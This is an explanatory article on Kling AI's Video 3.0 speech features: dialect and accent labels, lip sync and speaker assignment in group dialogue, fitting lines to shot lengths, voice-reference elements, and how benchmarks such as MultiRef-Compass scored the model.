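| tomorrow morning | 明天早上 (*míngtiān zǎoshang*) | 听朝早 (*ting jiu jou*) |

A Mandarin speaker would stumble reading this aloud. The first character of "tomorrow morning", for example, is the Mandarin word for "listen".

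The diner's clip tests whether a label can change the pronunciation, and the manager's clip tests whether the model can pronounce written Cantonese. Neither shows what happens if a user types a speech in Mandarin and adds "in Cantonese". The model might replace the Mandarin words with Cantonese ones, read the Mandarin words with Cantonese sounds, or just speak Mandarin. People in Hong Kong use Cantonese sounds this way when they read a newspaper aloud, but it would sound stiff in an office argument. Kling AI advises users to "simply tag" the dialect, but the line in its own example was also written in Cantonese. Users who don't know Cantonese would do better to have a Cantonese speaker write the line for them.

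### The varieties that Kling names

Kling AI names five Chinese varieties and three English ones for Video 3.0. Only three of the eight appear as labels in the guide's example prompts.

| Kling's label | What it normally means | Labelled example in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern | Mandarin of China's northeast | None |
| Beijing | Mandarin of the capital, close to the standard | None |
| Sichuanese | Mandarin of the southwest, with its own tones and some of its own words | None |
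| Taiwanese | Either Taiwan's Mandarin or Taiwanese Hokkien | None |
| Cantonese | Speech of Hong Kong and Guangdong | The office manager |
| American | English accent | None |
| British | English accent | The narrator of a perfume advertisement |
| Indian | English accent | The diner |

Both of Kling's lists end in "etc.", so Shanghainese or an Australian accent may work too. Kling AI again advertises "authentic dialects and accents" in its July audio guide, *Kling Video 3.0 Omni Audio* (2026), but doesn't list any there.

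Kling uses the diner to demonstrate automatic camera cuts rather than accents, and Kling AI used him for the same purpose in a post three days later. The prompt for the perfume narrator calls for a "lazy French female voice" with a British accent, which could mean a Frenchwoman who speaks English with a British accent or a British narrator with a languid delivery.

Kling names no regional variety of Spanish, Japanese or Korean. A user could type words from the Osaka dialect, such as あかん (*akan*, "no good"), but the sentence might still have Tokyo pitch. A user can also label Spanish dialogue as Mexican or Argentine, but the label may not produce the accent.

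In English, "Taiwanese" often means Taiwanese Hokkien, also called Taigi, which a Mandarin speaker can't follow without learning it. It can also mean Mandarin with a Taiwan accent. Kling AI doesn't explain which it means, but Mandarin seems more likely, since three of the other four Chinese labels are kinds of Mandarin and Hokkien would be a much bigger achievement. Having a character say "I don't know" would settle it, because the phrase is *wǒ bù zhīdào* in Mandarin, with any accent, and *guá m̄ tsai* in Hokkien. Until someone tries this, users who want the accent can avoid the ambiguity by writing "Mandarin with a Taiwan accent" in the prompt.

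### Why dialects are harder than accents

Besides their own words, dialects can have different tones and uncertain spelling, and developers usually have less transcribed speech to train on.

Shu, Peng and colleagues (2026, *DialectS2S*) ran into the problem of wording when they built a voice assistant for Sichuanese, Cantonese and the dialect of Tianjin, a city near Beijing. Language models that had to invent dialect conversations from scratch often produced repetitive ones, so the researchers had a language model rewrite existing Mandarin conversations in dialect wording before they generated the speech. A Kling user with a Mandarin script could have it rewritten the same way before generating the video.

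Tones are a separate difficulty because they can change while the written words stay the same. Cantonese has six tones, compared with four in Mandarin. The word 来 ("come") has a rising tone in standard Mandarin and a low falling one in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan. A model that has learned to read 来 with a rising tone must switch to the falling one whenever the prompt includes "Sichuanese", with no cue from the written character.

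Hokkien is harder still. The phrase *guá m̄ tsai* can also appear as *góa m̄ chai* in an older romanisation, or in Chinese characters, and writers don't always choose the same characters. *Breeze Taigi* (2026), a study of Taiwanese speech technology, lists these competing conventions, the complex sound system and the many regional accents among the reasons synthetic Taigi is difficult to evaluate.

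Phonetic input, as in MM-Sonate, can avoid some of these problems if the symbols match the dialect. *DiaMoE-TTS* (2025) describes a speech generator that uses the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has a symbol for every speech sound. It covers Cantonese, Southern Min (the group that includes Hokkien), the speech of Shanghai, Chengdu and several other cities, and two styles of Peking opera. It did slightly worse than commercial systems on some measures, and its developers suggest that covering so many dialects may lower the quality of each.

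Transcribed dialect speech is also scarce. *WenetSpeech-Min* (2026) presents about 10,000 hours of Southern Min from online media, with every utterance transcribed in Southern Min to match the sounds and in Mandarin to give the meaning. But it appeared seven months after Kling 3.0. Kuaishou may have had more dialect speech than academic researchers do, since people all over China post videos on its app.

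When dialect data is scarce, models tend to fall back on Mandarin. Shu and colleagues put spoken questions to six open voice assistants and used software to identify the language of each answer. The assistants nearly always answered Mandarin with Mandarin, but the highest rate any of them reached for answering a dialect in kind was 52% for Cantonese, 16% for Sichuanese and 2% for Tianjin. The researchers' own model reached 91% to 96% after training on about 3,600 synthetic exchanges in each dialect. The assistants had to work out the dialect from the question, whereas Kling's users name it, so these results don't show how often Kling would fail.

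*Voxlect* (2025) is closer to Kling's situation. It tested the speech generator CosyVoice 2 with written instructions to say a sentence in one of five dialects, and the researchers' colleagues who had grown up with those dialects rated the results. Cantonese scored highest and Tianjin, which is much closer to standard Mandarin, scored lowest, so distance from Mandarin doesn't seem to be what makes a dialect fail. Cantonese may benefit from more training data, while a dialect close to the standard can easily slip back into it. If Kling 3.0 behaves similarly, its speech in dialects close to the standard, such as Beijing and Northeastern, could be less convincing than its Cantonese.

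Errors in dialect speech may be more common in dialogue than in monologue. *SoulX-Podcast* (2025) reports error rates for synthetic speech, counted in Chinese characters instead of words. For Sichuanese, the rate was 3.8% with one speaker and 15.4% in dialogue, and for Cantonese it was 9.8% and 19.5%. The two conditions used different texts, and the developers think their speech recognition software caused some of the errors. Even so, a scene between two Sichuanese speakers is probably a harder test for Kling than the manager's monologue.

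### How to measure an accent

Researchers can measure an accent with a classifier, with language identification software, or by asking people. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues did all three with a method for adding accents to synthetic speech. To get a Hindi accent, they trained an English-capable speech model further on Hindi recordings while labelling them as English. They then subtracted the model's old weights θ_old from the new ones θ_new and added back a chosen fraction α of the difference:

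θ_accent = θ_old + α (θ_new − θ_old)

The accent is absent at α = 0 and at full strength at α = 1. Kling has no such control, so its users can only write "slight" or "strong" in the prompt and check the result.

The table below shows *Accent Vector*'s results for English speech (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026). The classifier's score is the average probability it gave the intended accent, before and after the extra training. The next column is the share of human answers that picked the right accent from seven, so guessing would give 14%.

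| Accent | Classifier, before → after | Correct human answers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 23% → 57% | 78% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 2% → 24% | 78% | 10.4% |
| Mandarin | 27% → 34% | 71% | 34.4% |
| French | 12% → 23% | 66% | 18.9% |
| Spanish | 16% → 40% | 54% | 17.3% |
| German | 14% → 27% | 54% | 11.0% |

People recognised the Hindi accent as often as the British one, although the classifier gave it a much lower confidence score. The Spanish accent scored higher than the Hindi one, but people recognised it less often. A classifier score alone could therefore greatly understate how recognisable the diner's accent is.

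Classifiers can also only assign speech to the categories their developers gave them. The one in *Voxlect*, for example, groups Shanghai with Jiang-Huai Mandarin, although linguists class Shanghainese as Wu, a different branch of Chinese. Classifiers can also misjudge mixed accents. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues blended Spanish and British accents equally, the classifier's probability for a British accent doubled, and its probability for a Spanish one fell by more than half. They suspect that the classifier is biased towards English accents, which were common in its training data. It might similarly miss any French features in the perfume narrator's accent.

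Language identification software is designed to tell languages such as Spanish and English apart, but it often labels strongly accented speech as the speaker's first language. These errors give a rough measure of accent. Software that distinguishes Cantonese from Mandarin can also provide a quick check on the manager, because it should detect if he slips into Mandarin. However, his English words might cause errors, and the software would probably classify Mandarin wording read with Cantonese pronunciation as Cantonese. Shu and colleagues checked the wording separately by having a language model grade the text of each answer.

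Word error rate is a poor measure of accents. In experiments by Lertpetchpun and colleagues, errors rose as the accent got stronger, partly because the recognition software had been trained mostly on American English. If the diner pronounced the *v* in "have" more like a *w*, as may happen in Indian English, the software could count an error even though the user wanted that pronunciation, so a clip with no Indian accent at all might get the best score.

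Wrong tones can go unnoticed in a transcript as easily as a wrong Spanish consonant. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (2026), a pronunciation test for Chinese news, lists this among its limitations. A character labelled as Sichuanese could speak with standard Mandarin tones and still get a perfect transcript.

Listeners notice more, but their background matters. The 16 people in the accent study all lived in the United States. They could recognise an Indian accent, but many might not tell a real one from a caricature. Exaggeration might even raise the score, because a stock comedy accent is easy to name. Listeners from Delhi and Chennai would be better judges, and they might first ask which Indian accent Kling's developers mean, since Hindi and Tamil speakers don't sound alike in English.

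An accent can also fade partway through a clip. If the diner orders his pasta with an Indian accent and then asks about drinks with an American one, a single score for the whole clip would combine the two accents. Scoring his lines separately would help, but the question about drinks takes only about 2.8 seconds at an ordinary pace. Lertpetchpun and colleagues excluded recordings shorter than three seconds from their training data because so little speech may not establish an accent. People therefore have to judge the accent in such short lines by ear.

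### What reviewers have tried

The most detailed hands-on dialect test of Kling 3.0 appears to be in 302.AI's *Kling O3实测* (2026), a review from the week after the launch. Kling O3 is another name for Video 3.0 Omni, according to Atlas Cloud's *Kling3.0 Models*, a vendor's product page. The reviewer supplied a picture of the Hong Kong actor Tony Leung Ka-fai and a prompt in which he plays a gang boss in a dim tea house and says in Cantonese, in a calm, gravelly voice, 后生仔唔好咁火气，饮啖茶先 ("Young man, don't be so hot-headed, have some tea first").

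Like Kling's office scene, this prompt has Cantonese wording. Its grammar is also Cantonese, with "first" at the end of the sentence instead of before the verb, as in Mandarin. The reviewer kept the first clip the model generated and gave it five stars out of five for sound and 4.5 overall. They praised the accurate lip sync and found the voice so convincing that they wondered whether it was the actor's own. The main flaw was that the teacup stuck to its saucer.

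This is encouraging, but it is one 12-syllable line, and 302.AI sells access to the model. The review has no separate score for the Cantonese. "Sound quality" could cover the voice, the room and the clink of the cup, and the reviewer doesn't comment on tones or pronunciation. The choice of actor may also have made the task easier. If the training data included his films, the model could have learned his face and his Cantonese together, which wouldn't help with an unknown face speaking Sichuanese.

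No named reviewer seems to have published a test of the Indian accent, or of Northeastern, Beijing, Taiwanese or Sichuanese speech, in Kling 3.0. In September 2026, 雷峰网's *实测 Seedance 2.5 vs 可灵 3.0，谁能让我们无痛当上视频导演？* compared Kling 3.0 with ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Its two tasks were a crayfish presenting a piece of software and a new ending for a television drama, and neither tested a dialect or accent. 爱范儿's Cantonese family dinner test used Kling 4.0.

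No one appears to have run a controlled accent test of the model either. ByteDance has published ratings of Chinese speech and opera, but those don't show whether an accent label works. A simple test would keep the diner's picture and words the same and change the label to "American", "British" or "Indian". It would also include a version with no label, because his appearance alone might prompt an accent. The model would need to generate each version at least a dozen times, and listeners from the relevant countries would judge the clips without seeing the labels.

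For now, anyone who needs a particular dialect could generate the speech separately and use KlingAvatar 2.0, as with French. A native speaker could check the speech first, so the user can correct the dialect before paying for any video. In July 2026 Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, a speech-only model, and planned to add 20 dialect voices, according to 智东西's *阿里甩出“配音”神器* (2026).

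## A family of four in a living room: who says which line, and whether the lips match

Kling AI demonstrates group dialogue with a family of four at home reacting to a plot twist, presumably in a film. An air conditioner hums faintly. The mother says softly that she didn't expect this plot at all, and the father agrees in a low, calm voice. The boy calls it "the best twist ever", and the girl nods and says she can't believe they did that.

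As in the Madrid prompt, each line has a name, a delivery note in brackets, a colon and the words to be spoken. The boy's part is "Boy (in an excited tone): It's the best twist ever!" The name identifies who in the user's picture should speak, and the note describes how. The girl's note also includes her nod, which gives the model a visible action to connect with her voice.

Without the names, very little in the prompt would show who says what. The father's "Yeah" suggests a reply, but the mother or either child could say it too. The delivery notes wouldn't be enough to identify every speaker, because both children sound excited. If any of the four people can speak any of the four lines, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign them, compared with four for two people and two lines. Even if each family member speaks exactly once, there are 24.

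The names work as long as only one person in the picture fits each one. In a family with two boys, the user would have to add a visible detail, such as "boy in the green pyjamas".

The brackets and colons are optional. Kling AI's July audio guide presents the same scene in ordinary prose, with "the father responds in a low, flat voice" followed by his words in quotation marks. Both versions keep each speaker's name, delivery and words together. A prompt that described everyone's mood first and then listed four quotations would contain the same information, but the model would have to infer who says each line.

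Neither version can express an interruption, because Kling's format puts the lines in a fixed order. A real family would probably talk over one another at a twist like this. The closest example to overlapping speech is in Kling AI's guide to Video 2.6, where a couple joke about a burnt egg and then say the last line in unison.

### Matching four lines to four faces

Kling calls this ability multi-character coreference. For the mother's line, the model has to find her in the picture, generate a voice that suits her, move her lips in time with it, and keep the other three mouths still. It then does the same for the father with a different voice.

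Kling AI claims that Video 3.0 "resolves speech confusion in complex scenes" and handles three or more characters better than 2.6, but it gives no success rate for either model. The family prompt is still some evidence of progress, because it doesn't use the "remains silent" notes found in many 2.6 examples or put "Immediately" between speakers.

fal's *Kling 3.0 Prompting Guide* is more cautious. fal, which sells access to the model through an API, repeats Kling's four 2.6 rules about labels, actions, voices and linking words, down to the same examples. It may simply have copied them, so this doesn't prove that 3.0 still needs them, but they are cheap insurance.

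For example, breaking the rule against pronouns did no harm in the terrace prompt because only one man was present, but "he says" could still be ambiguous in a scene with two men.

*MTAVG-Bench* (2026), an academic test of scenes with several speakers, names the different faults. The table applies some of these names to the family, using invented examples.

| Fault | How it might look in the living room |
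|---|---|
| Speaker turn swap | The father says the boy's line |
| Multi-lip single voice | The mother and the girl both mouth "Wow" |
| Phantom lip motion | The boy's lips move while nobody is speaking |
| Missing lip motion | The father's voice is audible, but his lips stay still |
| Narration shift | The girl's line becomes a voice-over |
| Audio-visual absence | The boy's turn comes, and he neither speaks nor moves his lips |

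Most of these wouldn't show up in a transcript. If the father says the boy's line, all 28 words of the scene are still correct, so the word error rate is zero. The lip-sync score could be excellent too, because the father's lips would match the words he speaks.

Other companies' models make similar mistakes. *One Take, Many Cameras* (2026) describes a method for showing an existing conversation from a new camera angle, and compares it with the video models MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0. In two of the examples, both models moved the listener's mouth, even though they had the original video and sound to work from. The method's developers had an interest in showing their rivals' failures, so the examples don't show how common the fault is.

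*AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of models that generate video and sound from text, found cruder errors. Some clips had speech in the wrong language, rhythmic noise instead of dialogue, or the wrong number of speakers.

### Dialogue across cuts

Cutting to a close-up of whoever is speaking keeps the other three mouths out of the picture, and Video 3.0 has two ways to produce such cuts. With the Multi-Shot switch on, the model sets the shots, framing and camera angles based on the prompt, though it may produce a single shot if that suits the scene better. Custom Multi-Shot, available once the switch is on, lets the user set the number of shots and the length and content of each. According to fal, a clip can have up to six shots. With the switch off, the model defaults to one continuous shot.

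The automatic mode is less work, but the user can't be sure that the camera will be on the father when he speaks. Kling AI (2026) recommends the custom mode in its August prompt guide for dialogue that needs exact timing. The family scene would fit into four close-ups of 4, 4, 3 and 3 seconds, or 14 seconds in all.

When a scene cuts back to someone who has already spoken, the model also has to keep that person's face and voice the same. *AVGen-Bench* includes a Kling 2.6 clip among its examples of inconsistent faces. Every model that *CAST-Bench* compared scored lower on both scenes with cuts and scenes with several speakers.

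A moving camera can separate two speakers without a cut. In an example from the guide to Video 3.0 Omni, a groom in the Icelandic mountains asks whether the wedding is too simple. The camera then circles to reveal the bride, who replies that the wind is their blessing. The model still has to generate a second face and voice, but it doesn't have to animate both faces while one of them speaks.

### Counting words against seconds

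In the custom mode, a line can be too long for its shot. In one Kling AI example, two characters, Mike and Cindy, sit face to face on a train. The 10-second clip has five shots. The first and last are wide shots without dialogue, and the three in between have one line each.

At 150 words a minute, dividing the number of words by 2.5 gives the seconds that a line needs:

| Line | Words | Time needed | Length of shot |
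|---|---|---|---|
| Cindy: "Where are we about to go?" | 6 | 2.4 s | 2 s |
| Mike: they are going somewhere with summer all year round | 15 | 6.0 s | 3 s |
| Cindy: "I love summer." | 3 | 1.2 s | 2 s |

Cindy's question is slightly too long, but she could say it a little faster. Her answer fits, with 0.8 seconds left for her to turn, smile and nod. Mike, however, would have to speak at twice the ordinary pace. His words are short, with only 17 syllables between them, so a fast talker might just manage the line in three seconds, but rushing would sound odd in a description of a place of endless summer.

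Kling AI says the model strictly follows the prompt in custom mode, but here it can't easily follow both the dialogue and the shot length. It could rush the line, cut it off, lengthen the shot, or let Mike's voice continue over the shot of Cindy, where it would overlap with her answer. Kling published the clip as a showcase, so the result was presumably acceptable, but the guide doesn't explain how the model resolved the conflict.

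A user could avoid the problem by giving Cindy's question 3 seconds and Mike's answer 6. The clip would then last 14 seconds, still within the limit. Mike could instead say "Somewhere it's always summer", which takes only 1.6 seconds.

Tight timing is common in Kling's examples. The Omni guide has two other English conversations with a set length for each shot, one on a sofa with a greedy dog and one beside a red phone booth. These two and the train example have nine lines in total, and five are too long for their shots at 150 words a minute. Most of the five are only slightly over, so this pace works better as a warning than as a strict limit.

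The smoker who says "pop" has a more serious timing problem. His speech has 28 words, and "pop" is the fourth. The prompt places that word between the sixth and eighth seconds of a 10-second clip, which leaves at most four seconds for the remaining 24 words. He would have to speak at least six words per second, much faster than normal speech. The prompt also puts the whole speech under the final shot, although the man is already talking in the earlier ones.

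fal's examples have the same weakness. In one, a couple argue in a kitchen at night. Their four lines total 22 words and need almost nine seconds, before counting a silence and a sigh, but the clip that fal shows with the prompt lasts only five. Unless fal trimmed it, the model must have hurried the argument or left some of it out.

For Chinese, it is easier to count syllables than words, since nearly every character is one syllable. The stand-up comedian in the Omni guide has 23 syllables to say in a four-second shot, or almost six a second, which is fast but possible in Mandarin.

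### What helps the lips match

The main advice in Kling AI's audio guide is to keep the speaker's face visible. The August guide recommends a close-up, or a medium close-up that shows the person from the upper torso up. If Kling 3.0 compresses the picture as Apollo does, a closer shot would preserve more detail in the lips. Apollo's grid has one position for every 16 pixels, so a mouth 32 pixels wide in a shot of the whole family would cover two positions. In a close-up, a mouth 160 pixels wide would cover ten, which leaves much more room to show the difference between the lip shapes for *m* and *f*.

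Short lines with simple grammar matter here too. "I can't believe they did that!" can come out in one breath, while "I never thought, given how the first half went, that they would do that" has a clause in the middle that needs its own pauses and change of pitch.

A delivery note beside the line, such as "whispers", affects the face as well as the voice. People barely open their mouths to whisper and open them wide to shout, so the note gives the model a single description for both. A whispered voice from a shouting face would look wrong even if the lips moved in time with the words. Kling AI suggests adding a note only when it matters to the scene.

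For Video 2.6, Kling AI also advised users to type English words in lowercase and keep capitals for acronyms and proper nouns, presumably because the model might spell out a word in capitals letter by letter. The 3.0 guides don't repeat this advice, but it is easy to follow, for example by typing "stop" in lowercase even when a character shouts it.

Some of Kling's own scenes don't follow the advice about faces. In the phone booth scene, the man asks his first question with his profile half in shadow, and smoke hides his face when he speaks again. The shadow and smoke make lip sync mistakes harder to see, though they don't improve the sync itself. A filmmaker could hide mistakes on purpose by showing the listener's reaction during a difficult line.

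### What users have found

Reviewers who tried dialogue in Kling 3.0 found it usable but uneven. Curious Refuge's *Kling 3.0 Review* gave the model 8.1 out of 10 and ranked it first among video generators, but listed lip sync among its weaknesses. The reviewers, who teach AI filmmaking, found that lip sync "doesn't always hit the mark" and that a good result might take extra time and money. In clips with several shots, close-ups from a fixed camera worked especially well, though the colours often changed between shots.

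A filmmaker called Khalil tested Video 3.0 Omni, without a separate lip-sync tool, on a scene for a longer project. In the scene, two people in a bar complain about working through the winter and consider moving to Costa Rica. According to Video Highlight's *Did Kling 3.0 Omni Finally Solve AI Dialogue?*, a summary of his video, he was pleased with small acting details such as smirks and eye movements. The rhythm of the speech was still a problem, and quality could drift in longer clips.

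Khalil therefore prefers clips of 6 to 8 seconds, each with one piece of acting. He first uses the multi-shot feature to get the scene from several angles, then generates each line separately from a still frame of the result. Kling's advertising, by contrast, promises a finished scene from a single generation. Khalil's method takes more editing, and the voices have to match from clip to clip, but a mistake in one line doesn't spoil the others. A 15-second clip with sound at the higher resolution costs 180 credits, and the user has to pay that again to regenerate it even if only the girl's last line is wrong.

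The Cantonese gang boss in *Kling O3实测* is still the best result, but he was the only visible speaker, so the model couldn't assign his dialogue to the wrong person.

None of these reviewers reports swapped speakers, cut-off lines or invented words in 3.0. This is only mildly reassuring, because Khalil's scene had two speakers and Curious Refuge doesn't say how many its dialogue tests had. No named user seems to have published a test with three or more speakers, although Kling claims the clearest improvement over 2.6 for such scenes.

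### A two-person prompt, before and after

The two prompts below are illustrations, not tested outputs. The first is for a 10-second clip and is likely to cause trouble:

> Two men are bent over a bicycle in a garage. He says, "Did you remember to buy the new chain when you went into town this morning, or do we have to go back?" He looks worried. "I thought you were buying it." "Well, one of us has to go." He laughs.

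Each "he" could refer to either man, and the last two lines have no speaker, so the model could give both to the same person. The men's faces point down at the bicycle, so their lips are hidden. The dialogue is also too long, since its 35 words need 14 seconds.

A corrected version uses Custom Multi-Shot and lasts 12 seconds:

> Shot 1 (2s): Wide shot of a garage, with light rain on the roof. A grey-bearded mechanic in a red apron and a teenage apprentice in a yellow cap face each other across a bicycle. Shot 2 (3s): Close-up of the mechanic holding up a broken chain. Mechanic (deep, tired voice): "Did you buy the chain?" Shot 3 (3s): Close-up of the apprentice looking up. Apprentice (light, worried voice): "I thought you were buying it." Shot 4 (4s): Medium shot of both, faces visible. The mechanic shakes his head while the apprentice listens with closed lips. Mechanic (deep, amused voice):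 "Well, one of us has to go."

The three lines now need 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 seconds, so each fits its shot and leaves time for the action. Each man keeps one label throughout, and the beard, apron and cap make the two easy to tell apart. The fourth shot is the riskiest because both faces are visible, so the prompt mentions the apprentice's closed lips. If his mouth moves anyway, the user could replace the shot with another close-up of the mechanic.

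## A character with a recorded voice: voice references and how well they hold

In an eight-second scene from Kling AI's guide to Video 3.0 Omni, Grace is eating cookies on a sofa when Alan walks in with a Samoyed. The dog lunges for the cookie in her hand and she says, "Hey! Watch your dog!" Alan sits next to her, lifts the dog away and says, "He just likes cookies more than me." Grace smiles and replies that at least the dog has good taste.

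The prompt uses the tags @Grace and @Alan for two elements (saved characters), each of which the user built from a short video. The model takes each character's looks and voice from that video, so the prompt doesn't describe anyone's face or voice. A third element, made from three pictures, supplies the dog, and a single image supplies the room. The model also uses the tags to match each line to its speaker.

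If the user puts Grace on a train next week, she should still sound like Grace.

### Two ways to build a speaking element

It is quicker to start with a 3- to 8-second video of one person. For Alan, the user could upload a clip or record one in Kling's app, which guides the person through a voice recording and several camera angles. Kling AI recommends that uploaded clips also show the character from more than one side. The user trims the clip, adds a name and description, and saves the element. If the voice in the video isn't suitable, the user can replace it with a separate recording.

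The other way is to add a voice to up to four pictures of a character. After the user uploads a front-facing picture, they can choose an existing voice or make one from a new recording. This suits characters that can't talk on camera, such as the statue in the guide that comes to life and says "I'm back." In both cases Kling saves the voice with the element, so the user doesn't have to mention it again in the prompt.

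Kling AI gives two lengths for the voice recording in the same guide, at least 3 seconds in the instructions and 5 to 30 seconds of one person speaking in the FAQ. The July audio guide also gives the 3-second minimum. *Custom Voice*, a page of Kling AI's API reference, and fal's *kling video create voice* both give 5 to 30 seconds. The shorter figure may come from video elements, which do have a 3-second minimum. A recording of 5 to 30 seconds meets both requirements.

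A shorter recording would capture less of how Alan speaks. At ten speech sounds a second, a three-second recording contains about 30 sounds, many of them repeats. English has roughly 40 different sounds, so the model would have to infer how Alan pronounces the rest. It would also have to infer how he shouts or laughs, because Kling AI recommends a neutral voice with steady emotion. Kling AI also advises users to check that the recording has no overlapping voices or loud music, which the model could treat as part of the voice.

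Developers can also take a voice from a video they generated earlier, but only if the video was made with Video 2.6 or Kling's avatar or lip-sync tools. They can't directly select a Video 3.0 clip to reuse a voice generated for a character. They could presumably download the clip and upload it, since the API accepts video files as voice recordings.

### How many references fit in one clip

Grace, Alan, the dog and the room use four of the seven places that Omni offers. The main limits are:

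| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pictures in one element | 4 |
| Video for one element | 3 to 8 seconds, one character |
| Images and elements in one clip | 7 in total |
| Elements when the user sets the clip's first frame | 3 |
| Images and elements alongside a video input | 4 in total, without native audio |
| Elements a user can create | 30 on the free plan, 500 on the most expensive |

Kling AI's API reference gives the limit for clips with a set first frame. If the user used the picture of the room as the first frame, Grace, Alan and the dog would still just fit within that limit.

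A "video input" is footage for Omni to edit or use as a reference for movement or style, which makes it different from a video element. If Grace silently eats cookies in the footage, the user would have to build an element from it and generate a new scene to give her a line.

Kling does not appear to have lifted this restriction for 3.0 since launch. The price table in the Omni guide was unchanged in October 2026. GMI Cloud's *kling v3 omni* and now.cn's *Kling-v3-Omni/多模态视频生成*, from two companies that resell access to the model, also require developers to turn sound off when they supply a video. Users can keep the footage's original sound, as in Picsart's *Kling V3 Omni*, but that doesn't help if Grace needs a new line. Kling 4.0 lets users combine saved voices with videos, so it may have removed the restriction.

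### Whether a voice survives a change of language

Suppose Grace speaks English in her video and the user gives her a line in Spanish. Her timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different even when they say the same words at the same pitch, should stay the same. Her accent is harder to predict, since the model could give her a native Spanish accent or an American one. Either might be right. A tourist in Madrid should sound foreign, while a company advertising in Spain probably wants its presenter to sound local.

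Kling AI doesn't promise either result, even in its tutorial on bilingual conversations. No named reviewer seems to have tested this. *MultiRef-Compass* includes English and Chinese speech but doesn't separate its results for copied voices by language.

OpenAI's instructions for its voice-copying service suggest that accents can need extra guidance even within one language. The company tells speakers to keep the same accent throughout the sample, and developers who use the voice in GPT-Live, its model for spoken conversation, have to name the accent again in their instructions to the model. A Kling user could add "with an American accent" to Grace's Spanish line, though nobody has shown that this works.

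For a fair test, a bilingual speaker could record different sentences in English and Spanish. The user would build an element from the English recording only and have the character speak Spanish. Software could then compare the timbre of the result with that of the real Spanish recording, while Spanish listeners judged the accent. The software would also need to compare the two real recordings with each other, because people can sound a little different in each language they speak.

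### How MultiRef-Compass tested references

*MultiRef-Compass*, from July 2026, is the most relevant published test of Kling 3.0 with references. It has 350 samples, each with a prompt and a set of reference materials. The main 300 fall into three groups: several views of one subject; mixtures of people, objects and places; and several subjects with different roles. The other 50 add reference videos and voices. About 70% of the prompts include speech.

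The researchers tested eight systems, six of which generate sound. They used 10-second clips at 1080p for the commercial models where possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did most of the scoring, on a scale from 1 to 5. It then compared all the models' scores on each item and corrected clear inconsistencies.

Four of the twelve authors, including the first, list the Kling Team as an affiliation, which gave them an interest in the outcome. Even so, Seedance 2.0 came first overall and Gemini-Omni second, with Kling 3.0 and HappyHorse 1.1 (which the paper spells "HappyHouse") close behind.

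The paper identifies the model only as "Kling 3.0". Video 3.0 Omni is the likelier candidate because Kling built it around multiple references and gave it voices for elements. The tests used only three reference inputs per sample, some of which combined several pictures, so they don't show how well Kling handles seven.

Grace and Alan's scene helps to explain what the researchers scored:

- Binding is about who looks like what and does what. If Grace held the dog and Alan ate the cookie, the clip would lose points. Each item on the checklist gets 5 points if it is right, 3 if it is partly right and 1 if it is wrong.
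- Speaker source is about who produces the speech. Alan's line gets 5 points if it comes from Alan, 3 if it comes from him in a voice of the wrong gender, and 1 if Grace clearly says it.
- Spoken content is about the words. Extra, missing or changed words cost points, but the wrong speaker doesn't. A correct English translation of a Chinese line gets 2 points.
- Timbre similarity is about whether Alan sounds like his recording. Only the 50 extra samples tested this.

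The paper's main text lists swapped voices among binding errors, but the instructions to Gemini limit the binding score to the picture. Any male voice from Alan's mouth would get full marks for speaker source. A model could therefore do very well on both scores without using the voice the user supplied.

### Where Kling ranked

The table gives results on the 300 main samples for the six models with sound. The last two columns give the shares of English and Chinese speech items that met a strict accuracy standard.

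| Model | Binding | Speaker source | Spoken content | Lip sync | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 4.64 | 4.85 | 4.79 | 3.17 | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemini-Omni | 4.63 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 4.53 | 98.1% | 76.7% |
| Kling 3.0 | 4.52 | 4.88 | 4.86 | 2.86 | 90.6% | 97.6% |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 4.57 | 4.94 | 4.85 | 3.10 | 89.9% | 100.0% |
| Wan 2.7 | 4.51 | 4.87 | 4.41 | 2.77 | 82.6% | 84.0% |
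| Vidu Q3-Mix | 4.36 | 4.83 | 4.28 | 3.16 | 74.1% | 75.0% |

The two models without sound, SkyReels-V3 and Wan2.1-VACE, scored 4.24 and 3.86 for binding.

Kling scored highest on spoken content, but only 0.009 points above HappyHorse. When the researchers repeated the scoring five times on 60 samples, the average for spoken content varied by about 0.014, so the two models are effectively tied.

Most of Kling's remaining mistakes were mild ones in English, such as an extra word, a repeated phrase or a natural paraphrase. Its score of 90.6% is consistent with far fewer than one word in ten being wrong. If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, a ten-word line has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of at least one mistake. Kling was more accurate in Chinese, at 97.6%, while Gemini-Omni scored 76.7% and sometimes changed words, spoke unintelligibly or switched to English.

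On speaker source, Kling lost 0.12 points out of a possible 4. That is about 3% of the clips Gemini scored if every mistake was a line from the wrong person, or about 6% if every mistake was a voice of the wrong gender. This is good, but the test left out clips in which Gemini couldn't tell who was speaking, and it didn't count a motionless mouth as evidence of the wrong speaker. Alan's line could play over his closed lips without lowering this score, and the researchers noticed speech without lip movement in some of the models' clips.

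Kling had the highest visual resemblance to the references of all eight models, scoring 0.616 against Seedance's 0.610, but it scored slightly lower than Seedance on fine details such as logos or jewellery, at 4.80 against 4.85. The model is evidently good at keeping a character's appearance, though it sometimes gives a prop or an action to the wrong character.

### Why the lip-sync score is uncertain

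Kling ranked fifth of six for lip sync, but only 47 of its clips were usable for that score. About 70% of the prompts included speech, so around 210 clips should have had dialogue, which means more than three-quarters of them were left out of the score.

The researchers kept only clips in which a visible speaker faced the camera steadily, because their software struggles with profiles, fast head turns and hidden mouths. The software measures how confidently it can match the sound to the lips (C) and how far apart the two are (D). After converting both to a range from 0 to 1, where higher is better, it combines them:

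score = 1 + 4 × (0.6 C + 0.4 D)

A clip with 0.5 for C and 0.4 for D would score 2.84, which is close to Kling's average.

Gemini-Omni had 84 usable clips because its speakers often faced the camera and kept still. Seedance, whose characters move more, had 47, as did Kling. The researchers warn that the software may mark down a moving face even when the result looks natural, so some of Gemini-Omni's large lead could come from how it frames people. That doesn't explain why Seedance scored higher than Kling with the same number of clips, although 47 is too few to be confident about a 0.3-point difference.

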